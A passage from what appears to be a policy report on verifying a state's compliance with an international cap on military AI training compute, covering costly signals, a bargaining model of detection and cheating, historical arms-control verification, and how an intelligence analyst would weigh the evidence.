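| Smaller power feed | Little, if it doesn't plan to grow | Most of its spare capacity | Generators or more efficient chips |
| Cluster in open view | Exposure to attack and spying | The chance to extend the site unnoticed | Forbidden work inside the building |
| Forfeit | Nothing, unless someone wrongly finds it guilty | The deposit, if caught | Avoiding detection |
| Cap in domestic law | Some freedom of action | Reputation at home, if the breach comes out | Secrecy or repeal |
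| Civilian sites opened first | Some commercial secrets | The option of diverting civilian chips | Using other chips |
| Expansion cancelled | Strength against third countries | Capacity it was counting on | Cancelling a plan that was never real |

A smaller power feed would limit the cluster much as removing chips would. The 8,000 chips need about 8 megawatts, while the original cluster needed about 20, and a rival could see from above that the substation was smaller. A military might prefer this because it could keep the other 12,000 chips as spares, but it could also power them again with generators. A limit in megawatts would also allow more computation as newer chips do more work per watt.

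Removing the fast cables that training needs may meet the condition better than either, because an honest state with a finished model would hardly miss them. Mikhail Gorbachev made a similar concession in December 1988, when he announced that the Soviet Union would cut 500,000 troops and withdraw thousands of tanks from Eastern Europe. The Soviet Union would have needed those tanks to invade the West but could defend itself with fewer.

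A state that gives up a planned expansion would find it hard to reverse the decision quickly or unnoticed, because it would have to put up new buildings. The United States could offer to shrink a project like the classified cloud that CoreWeave and Leidos are planning. The rival would need to believe that the original plan was real, though, and cleared land and paid deposits would be better evidence of that than a press release. Giving up capacity to reassure China would also make the United States weaker against Russia.

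Placing the cluster where outsiders can watch it helps mainly to establish its size. Patell and Guest suggest going further and housing chips in a country that the owner doesn't control. The owner would use them remotely, and the host could seize them if the owner broke its promise. No military would send a classified run abroad on those terms, but the Prover state could send its 12,000 surplus chips there for unclassified work. If it cheated, it could lose equipment that cost $360 million.

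Those chips would be a forfeit, as would money held by a third party. A forfeit deters cheating if its value, multiplied by the chance of detection, exceeds the gain from cheating. For the $2 billion model, a 90% chance of detection requires a deposit of at least $2.2 billion. If the model is at a hidden site with a 30% chance of detection, the deposit rises to $6.7 billion. An honest state could lose its deposit to a false verdict, so weaker verification also makes the forfeit more expensive for honest states. With a 1% risk of a false verdict, the larger deposit would cost an honest state $67 million on average.

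Someone also has to decide when the state loses the deposit. If the money comes back on a fixed date, a state that is cheating can wait for it. Patell and Guest point to the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a model for automatic penalties. Once a participant reported a serious breach, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. But even an automatic penalty depends on governments to carry it out. Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback in 2025 and the sanctions formally returned that September, but Russia and China refused to recognise them.

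Publishing the cap in domestic law constrains the government only if people at home can discover a breach and care about it. Secrecy makes discovery unlikely. Patell and Guest propose closing an American loophole that lets the defence secretary limit some details of the most secret weapons programmes to a handful of legislators. If a similar rule gave more legislators the FLOP totals, more people would have to lie to hide a breach. Such a rule would reassure a rival much less if China adopted it, because China's legislature and courts answer to the Communist Party. American rules can also change quickly. The 2023 executive order that required reports on large clusters lasted less than 15 months before a new president revoked it.

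Opening civilian sites first would be the easiest step, but a country planning to cheat could do the same, since it wouldn't need those sites for its secret run. Similarly, hostile players in the laboratory game often cooperated in the low-stakes opening round. Opening the sites would still help the rival count the country's chips, and it would let both sides practise inspections where a mistake wouldn't expose military secrets.

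### AI signals in practice

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, applied the four kinds of cost to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). It classed public commitments to test models as tied hands, investment in test facilities as a sunk cost, tools that account for chip use in data centres as an instalment cost, and more interpretable models as a reducible cost. This classification sorts costs by when a government bears them, not by whether they are higher for a government that cheats. A chip meter costs the same to run whether or not a government cheats. It is useful as a signal because it might expose cheating, so its value depends on how hard it is to fool.

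CSET studied signals about military AI, "democratic AI" and the release of large language models. It found that governments and companies don't always intend the signals they send, and that companies may judge the costs differently from governments. When a military trains on a commercial model, the government might promise restraint while its supplier advertises a larger classified cluster. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* says that public and private messages can be a powerful signal when governments and companies coordinate them. CSET also recommends rehearsing signals in exercises with rival states to find out how the other side would read them.

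The most prominent recent case is much weaker than anything in the table. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, according to the American account. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that these have no verification or enforcement and don't restrain either side's AI. She treats them as confidence-building measures, which can reduce the risk of accidents and misunderstandings. A state gives up almost nothing by joining, whatever it is training in secret, so joining is almost no evidence that it complies with a cap. But a state could sensibly use the channel to explain a gesture that required a larger sacrifice.

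### How a signal misleads or wears off

The rival may be unsure why the Prover state made the gesture. The state might have removed 12,000 chips because it had bought better ones, or cancelled an expansion because it ran out of money. Yoder argues that this ambiguity is a bigger problem when a state is trying to reassure a rival than when it is bargaining. A state making demands wants its rival to know what it cares about most, whereas a hostile state trying to look harmless benefits from confusion. A suspicious rival could even read the cut as evidence of a hidden site, because a state with such a site would lose little by making it.

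Governments also speak to several audiences at once. CSET warns that American statements about democratic AI could alienate partners that don't share those values and invite charges of hypocrisy. A leader who cuts a military computing cluster faces a similar problem at home. To calm critics, the leader may say that the forces have lost nothing important, which is what the rival fears.

Even a sincere signal is evidence only about the government that sends it. Patell and Guest work out when a rival should stop relying on it. If being deceived would harm the rival ten times as much as acting now to protect itself would, the rival should act once it sees more than a 10% chance that this government or a later one will change course. This holds even if the rival fully believes the present government.

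A state that expects to become stronger has a further reason to cooperate while it is weak. Yoder gives the example of China in the early 2000s. American observers could learn little from its cooperation, because even a hostile China would have had good reason to avoid confrontation until it was stronger. The same worry applies to the smaller cluster. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, then within about 16 months the remaining 8,000 chips could produce models as capable as those the original 20,000 could have produced at the start.

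## When partial proof is enough for a deal

After all the checks, searches and signals, the Verifier state still has some doubt. Whether it can accept that doubt depends on how much the other side would gain by cheating, how soon, and what happens if someone notices. Coe and Vaynman built a model that relates these factors to the chance of detection, to explain why states so rarely agree to limit their arms even though arming costs both sides a great deal. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, making them only slightly more common than wars between states.

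### One state that may arm and one that may respond

In the model, two states divide something they both want, such as influence over a region. The whole of it is worth 1 per period. Each period runs as follows:

1. The Verifier state either takes costly action (an attack, sanctions or an arms race) or offers the Prover state a share.
2. The Prover state decides whether to open itself to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection leads to conflict, as does costly action.
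3. If the Prover state accepts, it secretly decides whether to invest in arms.
4. Before the next period, the Verifier state may learn of the investment. The chance is higher if the Prover state is open to monitoring. An honest state never sets off an alarm.

In a secret AI run, a state invests by training beyond the cap and succeeds by finishing a model that changes the balance of power. It reveals its success at once because it wants to use the model to bargain.

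Without a deal, the Prover state arms and refuses monitoring. It refuses because, as Coe and Vaynman show, anything that monitoring revealed would help its rival in a conflict. It isn't hiding its intentions, since both sides know that it will arm. A deal would spare both states the costs of arming and conflict, leaving a gain they could divide.

### A deal without access

Suppose first that the Verifier state relies on its own satellites, spies and intercepted signals. A deal is possible if

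δ[λ + τc(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[WnB − VpB].

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Value of the next period relative to this one | 0.95 |
| λ | Chance that one period of cheating succeeds | 0.1 |
| τc | Chance per period of detecting cheating that has not yet succeeded, with the Prover state closed (c) | To be found |
| S | What the two states together gain from the deal, compared with its collapse | 2 |
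| k | Cost of one period of cheating | 0.1 |
| WnB | What the Prover state (B) could expect from a conflict once newly armed (n) | 9 or 17 |
| VpB | What it could expect under punishment (p), after the deal collapses | 3 |

With δ at 0.95, all periods together are worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 20, so if the deal collapsed, a tenth of the total value in dispute would be wasted.

The left side is what the Prover state stands to lose by cheating. The Verifier state can offer at most the whole surplus S as a reward for compliance. The Prover state loses that reward if its cheating succeeds, or if the cheating fails and the Verifier state detects it. The right side is the expected gain from cheating, minus the cost of cheating.

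In the example, the left side is 0.19 + 1.71τc. If success is worth 6 more than punishment (9 − 3), the right side is 0.47, so a detection probability of about 16% per period is enough. If success is worth 14 more (17 − 3), the right side is 1.23 and the Verifier state needs about 61%.

Such low figures can deter because a cheat needs ten periods on average to succeed and risks being caught in each one. If the chance of detection is 16% per period, the Verifier state catches a persistent cheat before it succeeds about 60% of the time. If the chance is 61%, it does so 85% of the time. By the same arithmetic, the 30% chance of catching a hidden site in an earlier example equals just under 5% per period, which is too low to deter cheating even for the smaller prize.

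These figures assume that only one state can cheat. The online appendix extends the model to cases where both can, and the surplus then has to outweigh both temptations at once. With the same numbers for each state and success worth 6, each would need to detect the other's cheating 44% of the time instead of 16%.

### A deal with access

If intelligence alone is too weak, the Prover state can open itself to monitoring. Detection then rises from τc to τo, but the Verifier state also learns things that would help it in a conflict. The deal now has to satisfy two conditions. The first is the old one with τo in place of τc, and with values for S and VpB that allow for an attack while the Prover state is exposed. The second is

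1 + δWoA − k + δ[λWnB + (1 − λ)VcB] ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

WoA is what the Verifier state (A) could expect from a conflict while its rival is open (o). VcB is what the Prover state could expect without a deal, after closing itself again. The left side adds up what each state could get by openly breaking the deal. The Verifier state would exploit what it has seen, and the Prover state would expel the inspectors and arm. The 1 is the current period, which the two states have already divided. If the sum exceeds the total of 20, no division can satisfy both.

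Suppose a conflict today would be worth 15 to the Verifier state and 3 to the Prover state, with the remaining 2 lost. If successful cheating is worth 14, the left side is 19.33 before monitoring reveals anything. The Verifier state's prospects can then rise from 15 to about 15.7 before the deal breaks. If successful cheating is worth only 6, they can rise to 16.5.

Coe and Vaynman call the resulting conflict the transparency–security trade-off. Detection must be high enough to deter cheating but low enough to protect the Prover state's security. Suppose success is worth 14, intelligence alone detects 30% of cheating, and each further ten percentage points of detection shift 0.15 of the value of a conflict from the Prover state to its rival. A deal is then possible at any detection level between about 64% and 77%. The minimum is slightly above 61% because the Prover state has to concede more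 to its rival and so gains less by complying. If each ten points shift 0.3 instead, the minimum rises to 67% and the maximum falls to 54%, so no level works.

Coe and Vaynman prove that if monitoring exposed nothing, a deal would always be possible, even without certain detection and however much a state stood to gain by arming. The proof assumes periods too short for a state to arm much in any one of them.

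### Good intelligence and decisive leads

In the model, a strong intelligence service raises τc, so it can support deals that need no access at all, even though such a service might seem the hardest to satisfy. With a 30% chance of detecting cheating each period, intelligence alone would be enough for any agreement under which successful cheating was worth less than about 8.4.

Negotiators can also choose limits that make cheating less useful. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden bombs matter more when the rival has none. By the same reasoning, a cap that leaves both states with strong models needs less proof than a ban on training.

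A lead that leaders consider decisive raises the required chance of detection from 16% to 61%. Faster success raises it too. If the chance of success per period doubled to 0.2, the required chance of detection for the smaller prize would rise from 16% to 43%. Many people who worry about military AI expect the advantage to be both large and quick.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the same belief should make rivals more willing to cooperate, because racing to build superintelligence would risk war with a frightened rival, loss of control over the system, and a coup by whoever ran the project. Superintelligence here means AI powerful enough to overwhelm other great powers' militaries. In the paper's game, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The printed table swaps the last two figures, but the argument needs this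 order.) Holding back is then the better choice for any state that thinks its rival is at least 11% likely to do the same.

In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the danger increases S. If S were 4 instead of 2, a prize worth 14 would require only a 25% chance of detection. But this helps only if leaders believe in the danger, and a government that trusts its own engineers will give more weight to the prize than to the risk. A military model trained with slightly more than 10²⁶ FLOP may also be useful to a cheat without threatening anyone's survival, in which case S stays small.

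The level of detection a deal requires also changes over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between a leading country and a follower. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that secretly resumed development would reach the frontier sooner. In the paper's example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months two years later. From month 19, when catching up would take 6.9 months, monitoring good enough to deter cheating costs more than the deal is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to about month 32, and doubling it rules out a deal from the start.

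The number of months depends on invented payoffs, so it is less reliable than the direction of the result. Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses but not the secrets it exposes. Coe and Vaynman count the secrets but leave out the resources, because they consider inspectors' salaries trivial beside the cost of an arms race. A military would have to spend the resources and expose the secrets, so its agreement would presumably expire sooner than the one Gan models.

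### Warships, missiles and what rivals could see for themselves

We can roughly test the model against history. If it is right, we should find that rivals mostly limited what they could monitor without each other's help, and accepted inspections only where these revealed few secrets.

The great powers limited large warships in the Washington treaty of 1922 and the London treaty of 1930, without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers followed the work, so the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one before long. Nobody could detect a small excess in tonnage, but the navies considered it unimportant. The limits held until the mid-1930s, when political changes in Germany and Japan ended them.

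The same powers discussed limits on armies and air forces and agreed on none. A factory for civilian aircraft could switch to making bombers, and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly. Inspections could have worked, since the Allies had supervised Germany's disarmament closely and thought the results reliable. Britain refused to be inspected because its stocks of war material were dangerously low, and one minister spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". If inspectors exposed the shortage, France would doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. A state with a secret AI cluster could refuse inspections for the same reason. It may want to hide from its allies, as much as from its rival, that its model works badly.

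A limit on the largest data centres, such as Huawei's at Horinger, might be checked without access to the sites, as with battleships. Finding the 7,900 hidden chips that could break the cap in a year would probably require access, as with aircraft factories.

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union mostly agreed to limits that each could check for itself. The 1963 test ban, for example, left out underground tests because the sides could not agree on inspections. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the numbers of missiles and bombers, with inspectors to check. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately decided that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own plants either. SALT I, signed in 1972, succeeded without inspectors. It limited silos and submarines instead of the missiles themselves, because each side could count launchers by satellite.

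The treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows that a state can change its estimate of the damage inspections would do even when its weapons stay the same. In a 1986 Politburo debate about inspecting forces in Europe, the head of the Soviet General Staff objected that foreigners would see how disorganised the divisions there were. The political leaders overruled him because they had concluded that inspectors would embarrass the generals without weakening the country.

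Coe and Vaynman's cases, which also include Iraq, cover arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. But much of the evidence is what officials said about inspections, and officials can cite the risk of espionage to avoid a deal they dislike for other reasons. The United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would have rejected at home, confident that the Soviet Union would refuse first. The proof a state demands is therefore weak evidence of how much it needs.

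### When military and civilian uses look alike

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask which technologies make the trade-off severe. They compared two features of 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. One is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, which determines how much monitoring a deal needs. The other is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how much an inspector would learn about things outside the deal.

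| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: several agreements | Warships, aircraft: agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Production of nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

They call the last combination a "dead zone". The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons and failed. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also destroy it, and Soviet negotiators kept asking to include the American Space Shuttle in the ban. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban, and that the disclosures needed to check compliance could create an unacceptable risk.

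The Biological Weapons Convention is the one agreement in this group. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) compares its verification problems with those of AI. The convention has major gaps in verification, and in 1991 the United States opposed stronger monitoring, mainly to protect its own biodefence programme.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone because military and civilian systems will look alike from outside, and both armies and companies will use AI for nearly everything. They suggest that states regulate what others do with AI, because harmful acts are easier to observe than capabilities. But a rival can then respond only after the harm is done.

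A compute cap avoids part of this problem because it covers civilian and military training alike. The Verifier state doesn't have to tell them apart, only to know how much computing the run used. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option that the interwar powers never took, which was to ban all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Violations would have been easy to spot, but the ban would have hurt these countries' economies. A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP imposes the same kind of economic burden on every company that wants to train a larger model.

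The cap doesn't address the second feature. A secret military run is an especially bad case because the example cluster trains a model and then runs it for the armed forces, so anyone who monitors the training also learns about the operations. *The Manhattan Trap* suggests keeping the clusters that train the most advanced models separate from those that run military AI. The missile talks partly support this. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the success of SALT I, while Vaynman and Volpe credit a change in the rockets. In the early 1960s, Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By 1971 the missiles stood in silos, and American analysts could easily tell the two apart. Both changes probably helped, but a state can deliberately make its military systems easier to distinguish from its other ones.

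### Where the model does not fit a secret run

The model leaves out false alarms, which real checks on AI clusters produce. Coe and Vaynman expect a modest rate of them to make little difference to their conclusions, but in this example it makes a large difference. If every alarm, true or false, ends the deal, a false alarm in 1% of periods raises the required level of detection for the smaller prize from 16% to 23%, and a rate of 5% raises it to 48%. With the larger prize and a 5% rate, no level of detection is enough. An honest state gains less from a deal that may collapse by accident, so it has less to lose by cheating. A series of escalating, quiet technical checks, like the one for sealed logs, would reduce this risk.

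In the model, the Verifier state also has an independent chance of detection in every period. This assumption fits inspectors who draw new log entries each week, but it fits a hidden site much less well, because a satellite that misses a tunnel in January will probably miss it in February. A detection rate of five per cent a month may then mean that the Verifier state finds one site in twenty in the first month and never finds the others.

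On the other hand, the model's timing favors a cheating state, because cheating can succeed in the first period, whereas a real training run takes months. If the chance of detection were an independent 16% each month, a state that needed 12 months would finish undetected only 12% of the time.

Both states in the model know exactly what success is worth, but the rival of a state with a secret AI programme has to guess. If the Verifier state can detect 30% of cheating but cannot tell whether success is worth 6 or 14, it does not know whether its intelligence is sufficient for a deal, and a cautious government will assume 14.

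Vaynman argues that uncertainty about a rival's motives can help states reach an agreement. If a government is 90% sure that its rival will cheat, it won't sign. If political change in the rival country reduces that to 50%, an agreement may be worth the risk, but only with intensive monitoring. Rivals that used to trust each other and are starting to have doubts can manage with light monitoring. States that train military AI in secret mostly start from distrust, so they would need intensive monitoring, which is the kind their secrecy makes hardest to arrange.

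Detection deters violations only if a response follows. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what that response should be. In the model, the deal collapses, and conflict or an arms race follows. Detection therefore doesn't deter violations if the Verifier state would rather overlook a breach than lose the agreement.

### Whether private checks remove the trade-off

In the model, more monitoring never makes the monitored state safer and usually makes it more vulnerable. Sealed logs and secure evaluation rooms are meant to avoid this by letting a rival test a claim without seeing the evidence. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building a similar function into AI chips, which would act as a trusted third party between states. The proposal responds to the worry that current methods would require states to disclose so much that they would compromise national security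 and pass technology to rivals.

If such a system worked perfectly, the model would still apply, as the case in which monitoring exposes nothing and a deal is always possible. Actual designs come closest to this for the declared run. A rival learns very little about the AI model from a weekly pass or fail, probably much less than an inspector would learn by walking through the building. Some exposure remains, because the equipment sits inside the data centre and might record more than agreed. Even under the missile treaty, after years of work on a sensor designed to protect secrets, Soviet officials complained that the sensor's images were several centimetres larger than the agreement allowed.

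Private checks also cover only the chips that the Prover state has declared. A state that wanted to cheat would use a hidden site instead, where the chance of detection is about 5% per period, too low to deter cheating even for a prize worth 6. To raise that chance, the Verifier state needs better intelligence or access to military bases, where the trade-off is most severe.

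## What a rival's intelligence service would accept

The bargaining model takes the chance of catching a cheat as known, but in a real dispute somebody has to estimate it. Suppose an analyst in the Verifier state's intelligence service must tell her ministers how likely it is that the Prover state is breaking the cap. She has the results of the checks on the declared cluster, the inspectors' reports, and whatever her own service has found out. She has never seen the classified model and doesn't expect to.

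### How much a passed check should change her mind

Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that the Prover state is cheating. The state then passes every check on its declared cluster. An honest state would pass 99% of the time and a cheat 10% of the time. Imagine 1,000 states in this position. Of the 300 cheats, 30 pass, and of the 700 honest states, 693 pass. Only 30 of the 723 states that pass are cheats, so her suspicion should fall to about 4%. The general formula is

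suspicion after a pass = pc ÷ [pc + (1 − p)h],

where p is her suspicion beforehand, c is the chance that a cheat passes and h is the chance that an honest state passes.

Now suppose that half of all cheats use a hidden site, which these checks don't cover, and that the checks catch the other half. A cheat then passes 50% of the time, and her suspicion after a pass is 150 ÷ 843, or about 18%. Repeating the checks wouldn't reduce this, because a cheat with a hidden site would pass every time. The 18% may be too low, because a careful cheat would choose the hidden site. If all cheats did, a pass would leave her suspicion at 30%.

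A failed check can be much more informative, but only if honest states seldom fail. With the first set of figures, the probability that a state that fails is cheating is 97%. If honest states failed 30% of the time, which is roughly their chance of a false alarm in a year of weekly draws, that probability would be only 56%.

Nobody can measure the 30% she started with. It reflects what she thinks of the Prover state's leaders, their past conduct and how much they would gain by cheating. Other analysts will start elsewhere, and passing the same checks will leave them with very different suspicions:

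| Suspicion before the checks | After a pass, if 10% of cheats pass | After a pass, if 50% of cheats pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 5% |
| 30% | 4% | 18% |
| 90% | 48% | 82% |

The acceptable probability of deception depends on the stakes. If building a matching cluster costs $1 billion and being deceived would cost $10 billion, Patell and Guest's rule for relying on a signal sets the limit at 10%. The analyst could then recommend relying on the agreement if the estimated probability were 4%, but not if it were 18%.

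### Staged proofs and secret sources

The analyst must also consider whether the Prover state arranged the evidence to mislead her. The 10% pass rate for cheats presumably came from trials in which engineers played the cheat for a few weeks. A real cheat could study the rules for years, practise on copies of the equipment and submit to the checks only once it expected to pass. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that a cheat could stage a proof that always passes, the overall pass rate for cheats rises from 10% to 28%. Her estimate of the chance that the state is cheating, given a pass, then rises from 4% to 11%.

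Evidence is harder to stage if the Verifier state chooses what to look at shortly before the inspection. A chip count at a site it named that morning is stronger evidence than the same count at a site its hosts offered to show. The Verifier's own sources may also mislead it. In the Second World War, German intelligence trusted a network of agents in Britain that British intelligence controlled. In 1944 those agents helped convince Berlin that the main Allied landing would come near Calais.

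A good secret source can still reduce her doubt. Suppose her service has an informant in the Prover state's military procurement office who would have had a 60% chance of noticing a hidden site, and who has noticed nothing. Her suspicion then falls from 18% to 8%. But her government can't tell its legislators or allies why it is confident, so they will have to judge the agreement on the public evidence. The Prover state doesn't know about the informant either, so it can't tell how much trust it would lose if the informant were arrested.

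If the informant does report a hidden site, using the report may destroy the source. In 1995 American satellites photographed India's preparations for a nuclear test. The American ambassador showed the images to Indian officials, and India held off testing. But the images also showed the officials what the satellites could detect. In 1998 Indian engineers did much of the work at night and concealed the rest, and the tests took the CIA by surprise.

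The analyst can hide a tip about a building the same way she would hide one about a log entry, by adding harmless buildings to her list. But inspections are limited, and each harmless building she adds uses one up.

### Three inspections or seven

The United States and the Soviet Union argued for years over how much evidence they needed to verify a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments in other countries could detect the tremors from many underground explosions but couldn't always distinguish them from earthquakes, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. An inspector on Soviet soil could also look at other things, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, regarded American demands for inspections as a cover for spying.

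By early 1963 Khrushchev had offered three inspections a year. The United States, which had once wanted 20, was asking for seven. Three and seven were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept. No seismologist had produced either number, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*, an article on lessons from arms control for AI. Kennedy needed the votes of two thirds of the Senate, where many members distrusted any ban. Khrushchev told the American editor Norman Cousins that he had persuaded his ministers to accept three because he believed this would satisfy the Americans.

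An invented example shows the difference between the two numbers. Suppose 75 unexplained tremors occur in a year, five of them are secret tests, and inspectors choose which to visit at random. Three visits would include at least one test 19% of the time, and seven would do so 40% of the time. Real inspectors would do better by starting with the most suspicious tremors. But a government cannot learn from this kind of calculation whether a 19% risk of exposure is enough to deter its rival, or whether the higher risk is worth four more visits by foreign inspectors.

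Both sides of the test ban debate in Washington used technical uncertainty to support their case. A bomb set off in a large enough underground cavity produces a much weaker tremor, an effect called decoupling. Its usefulness to a cheat depended on the rock, the work of digging the cavity, and what else might reveal the test. Drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of these debates, Daley describes how opponents of a ban chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as disqualifying. Supporters stressed how hard decoupling would be and what would happen to a state that got caught.

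The two sides never agreed on a number of inspections. In August 1963 they signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, the kind that required inspections. Both went on testing underground for more than 25 years. A ban on underground tests might still have failed if they had agreed on five inspections, because they also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty.

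A compute cap invites the same argument, because the parties would have to decide how small a hidden run the checks must detect, with what probability and how quickly. Daley expects some objections to expose real defects and others to come from people who want to stop the agreement and present their demands as engineering requirements.

### Whether more proof leads to more demands

Daley mainly argues that the problems of verification make each other worse. Suppose the Prover state agrees to release a weekly pass or fail result for its cluster, along with power readings. The Verifier state's analysts combine these with satellite images, job advertisements and chip deliveries, and work out when the military retrains its model. The Prover state finds out and cuts the reports to one a month. The Verifier state now knows less about compliance, and its legislators use the uncertainty to demand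 inspectors. Inspectors expose more than the reports did, so the Prover state becomes even more cautious.

In Daley's account, AI makes each step worse, because the software that spots a forbidden run can also extract military secrets from harmless-looking data. The Prover state also has to consider what future software might extract from records its rival has kept for years, so better monitoring software can make an agreement harder to reach.

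Daley therefore asks for filterability. The equipment should separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and the inspected state should be able to check what the other side collected, kept and passed on. Engineers would test how much information leaks when a rival repeats its questions and combines the answers with other sources. Recent work has reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that filterability holds across a whole agreement against a hostile state. Daley also wants experts to test the doubts by working out in advance which ways of cheating are realistic. They would disclose their funding, repeat each other's tests and publish the range of uncertainty. Daley says these measures would only slow the cycle.

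The missile treaties are the best evidence that the cycle can stop, since the American demand shrank to watching one factory gate. Later agreements kept the arrangement going, and *If you can't trust then verify* recounts that American inspectors stayed outside the Russian factory for two decades while Russians watched a plant in Utah. The inspectors did not need wider access each year, because the rule that a banned missile had to pass through the gate did not change. AI is less stable, because as training methods improve and a lower cap becomes necessary, the Verifier state has good reasons to ask for more, even if nobody in its government is trying to wreck the deal.

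Daley applies the argument to an agreement weaker than a cap, in which the United States and China would each declare every large training run in advance and let the other monitor it. Each could keep developing AI but would have less reason to fear a surprise. A state that expected a small lead to become permanent would refuse even this, because a warning would help its rival catch up. The warning also has to come before the Prover state has finished the model and copied it.

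### Worst cases and layers of checks

Panda and McKeon, who come from nuclear policy, warn AI researchers against designing verification around the worst case. They accept that governments can't ignore such cases, and that American planners never stopped fearing a Soviet first strike. But they argue that uncertainty about a rival's abilities can push a government into costly decisions. In the late 1950s, for example, many American politicians warned that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, and the United States sped up its own programmes. In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers.

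A worst-case standard would also remove much of the reward for honesty. If the analyst insists on proof that no hidden site exists anywhere, an honest state will fail her test just as a cheat would. Her government will then build its matching cluster either way, and the honest state will have gained nothing by exposing its secrets.

Her ministers could answer that ordinary risk assessment gives the same result when the stakes are high enough. If the harm from being deceived were 100 times the burden of protecting the country, they could accept at most a 1% chance of deception, so 4% would be four times too high. They would then need either better evidence than any current design offers or a way to limit the damage a cheat could do. That demand would be fair for a weapon that could decide a war in a week, but much less fair for a model that somewhat improves intelligence reports.

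Several researchers think that technical work could reduce the doubt to a level governments would accept. Baker, who compared AI with nuclear arms control, concludes that the foreseeable problems could shrink to levels that nuclear negotiators have managed. States would first have to develop secure, affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets. They would also have to set up an incomplete verification system early, with the legal powers and precedents to close its gaps quickly once leaders wanted to. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Harack and others, outlines a scheme whose main parts are simple verification hardware in each data centre and a separate data centre, checked by both sides, that can examine private records. Harack and others expect severe political resistance to detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons, so they are much more optimistic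 about verifying training than about verifying use.

Baker and colleagues describe three layers that rely on people instead of chips: whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. Suppose each layer independently had a 30% chance of exposing a hidden site. Together they would miss 34% of hidden sites, so if they found nothing, the analyst's suspicion would fall from 18% to about 7%. The real drop would be smaller, because a small and loyal team could defeat more than one layer.

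Joint experiments have helped settle a dispute like this before. A treaty signed in 1974 limited the size of underground nuclear tests, but the United States delayed ratifying it, partly because it doubted that it could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In 1988 scientists from each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The treaty entered into force in 1990, with new rules for such measurements. The experiments were not the only reason, since relations between the two countries had improved a great deal by then.

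Time is the main difficulty for this programme, since the on-chip parts alone could take up to eight years to develop and deploy widely. Scientists spent two decades testing methods that went into the comprehensive test ban of 1996, and Daley takes this as proof that shared testing can come before political agreement. But Daley thinks two decades is too long for AI and suggests short rounds of testing, which could begin as separate national exercises or unofficial ones.

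### The case against any agreement

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that the whole effort is misguided. The article was published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank that has long criticised arms control. They believe China favours limits because it intends to break them, and because it is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down. They argue that the United States would obey the rules because its legal system would enforce them, whereas the Communist Party would make sure that its members did not obey them.

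They also consider verification almost impossible, because the same model can do legal work and then help with a cyberattack without any change that an inspector could find. They expect even proven violations to go unpunished, as happened when Germany broke the Treaty of Versailles and the victors knew but lacked the will to act. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, extends this argument to a century of agreements. In the foreword, Keith Payne adds that officials in Washington come to value the negotiations for their own sake and so avoid confronting a rival that cheats.

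Dodge and Hochberg argue instead for denying China and its allies the means to compete, including chips, the machines that make them, rented computing power and skilled staff. They cite estimates that the West's control over these supplies will last another five to ten years.

Their point about legal work and cyberattacks is a strong objection to rules on how a state may use a model, but it matters much less for a compute cap, because a training run needs a measurable amount of computing whatever the model does afterwards. Their alternative also requires some of the same information that an agreement would. They describe how men in Singapore allegedly lied about the destination of servers with restricted chips, and how Chinese organisations sought access to such chips over the internet. To stop this, the United States would have to know where the chips are and who is using them, and China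 would have no reason to help.

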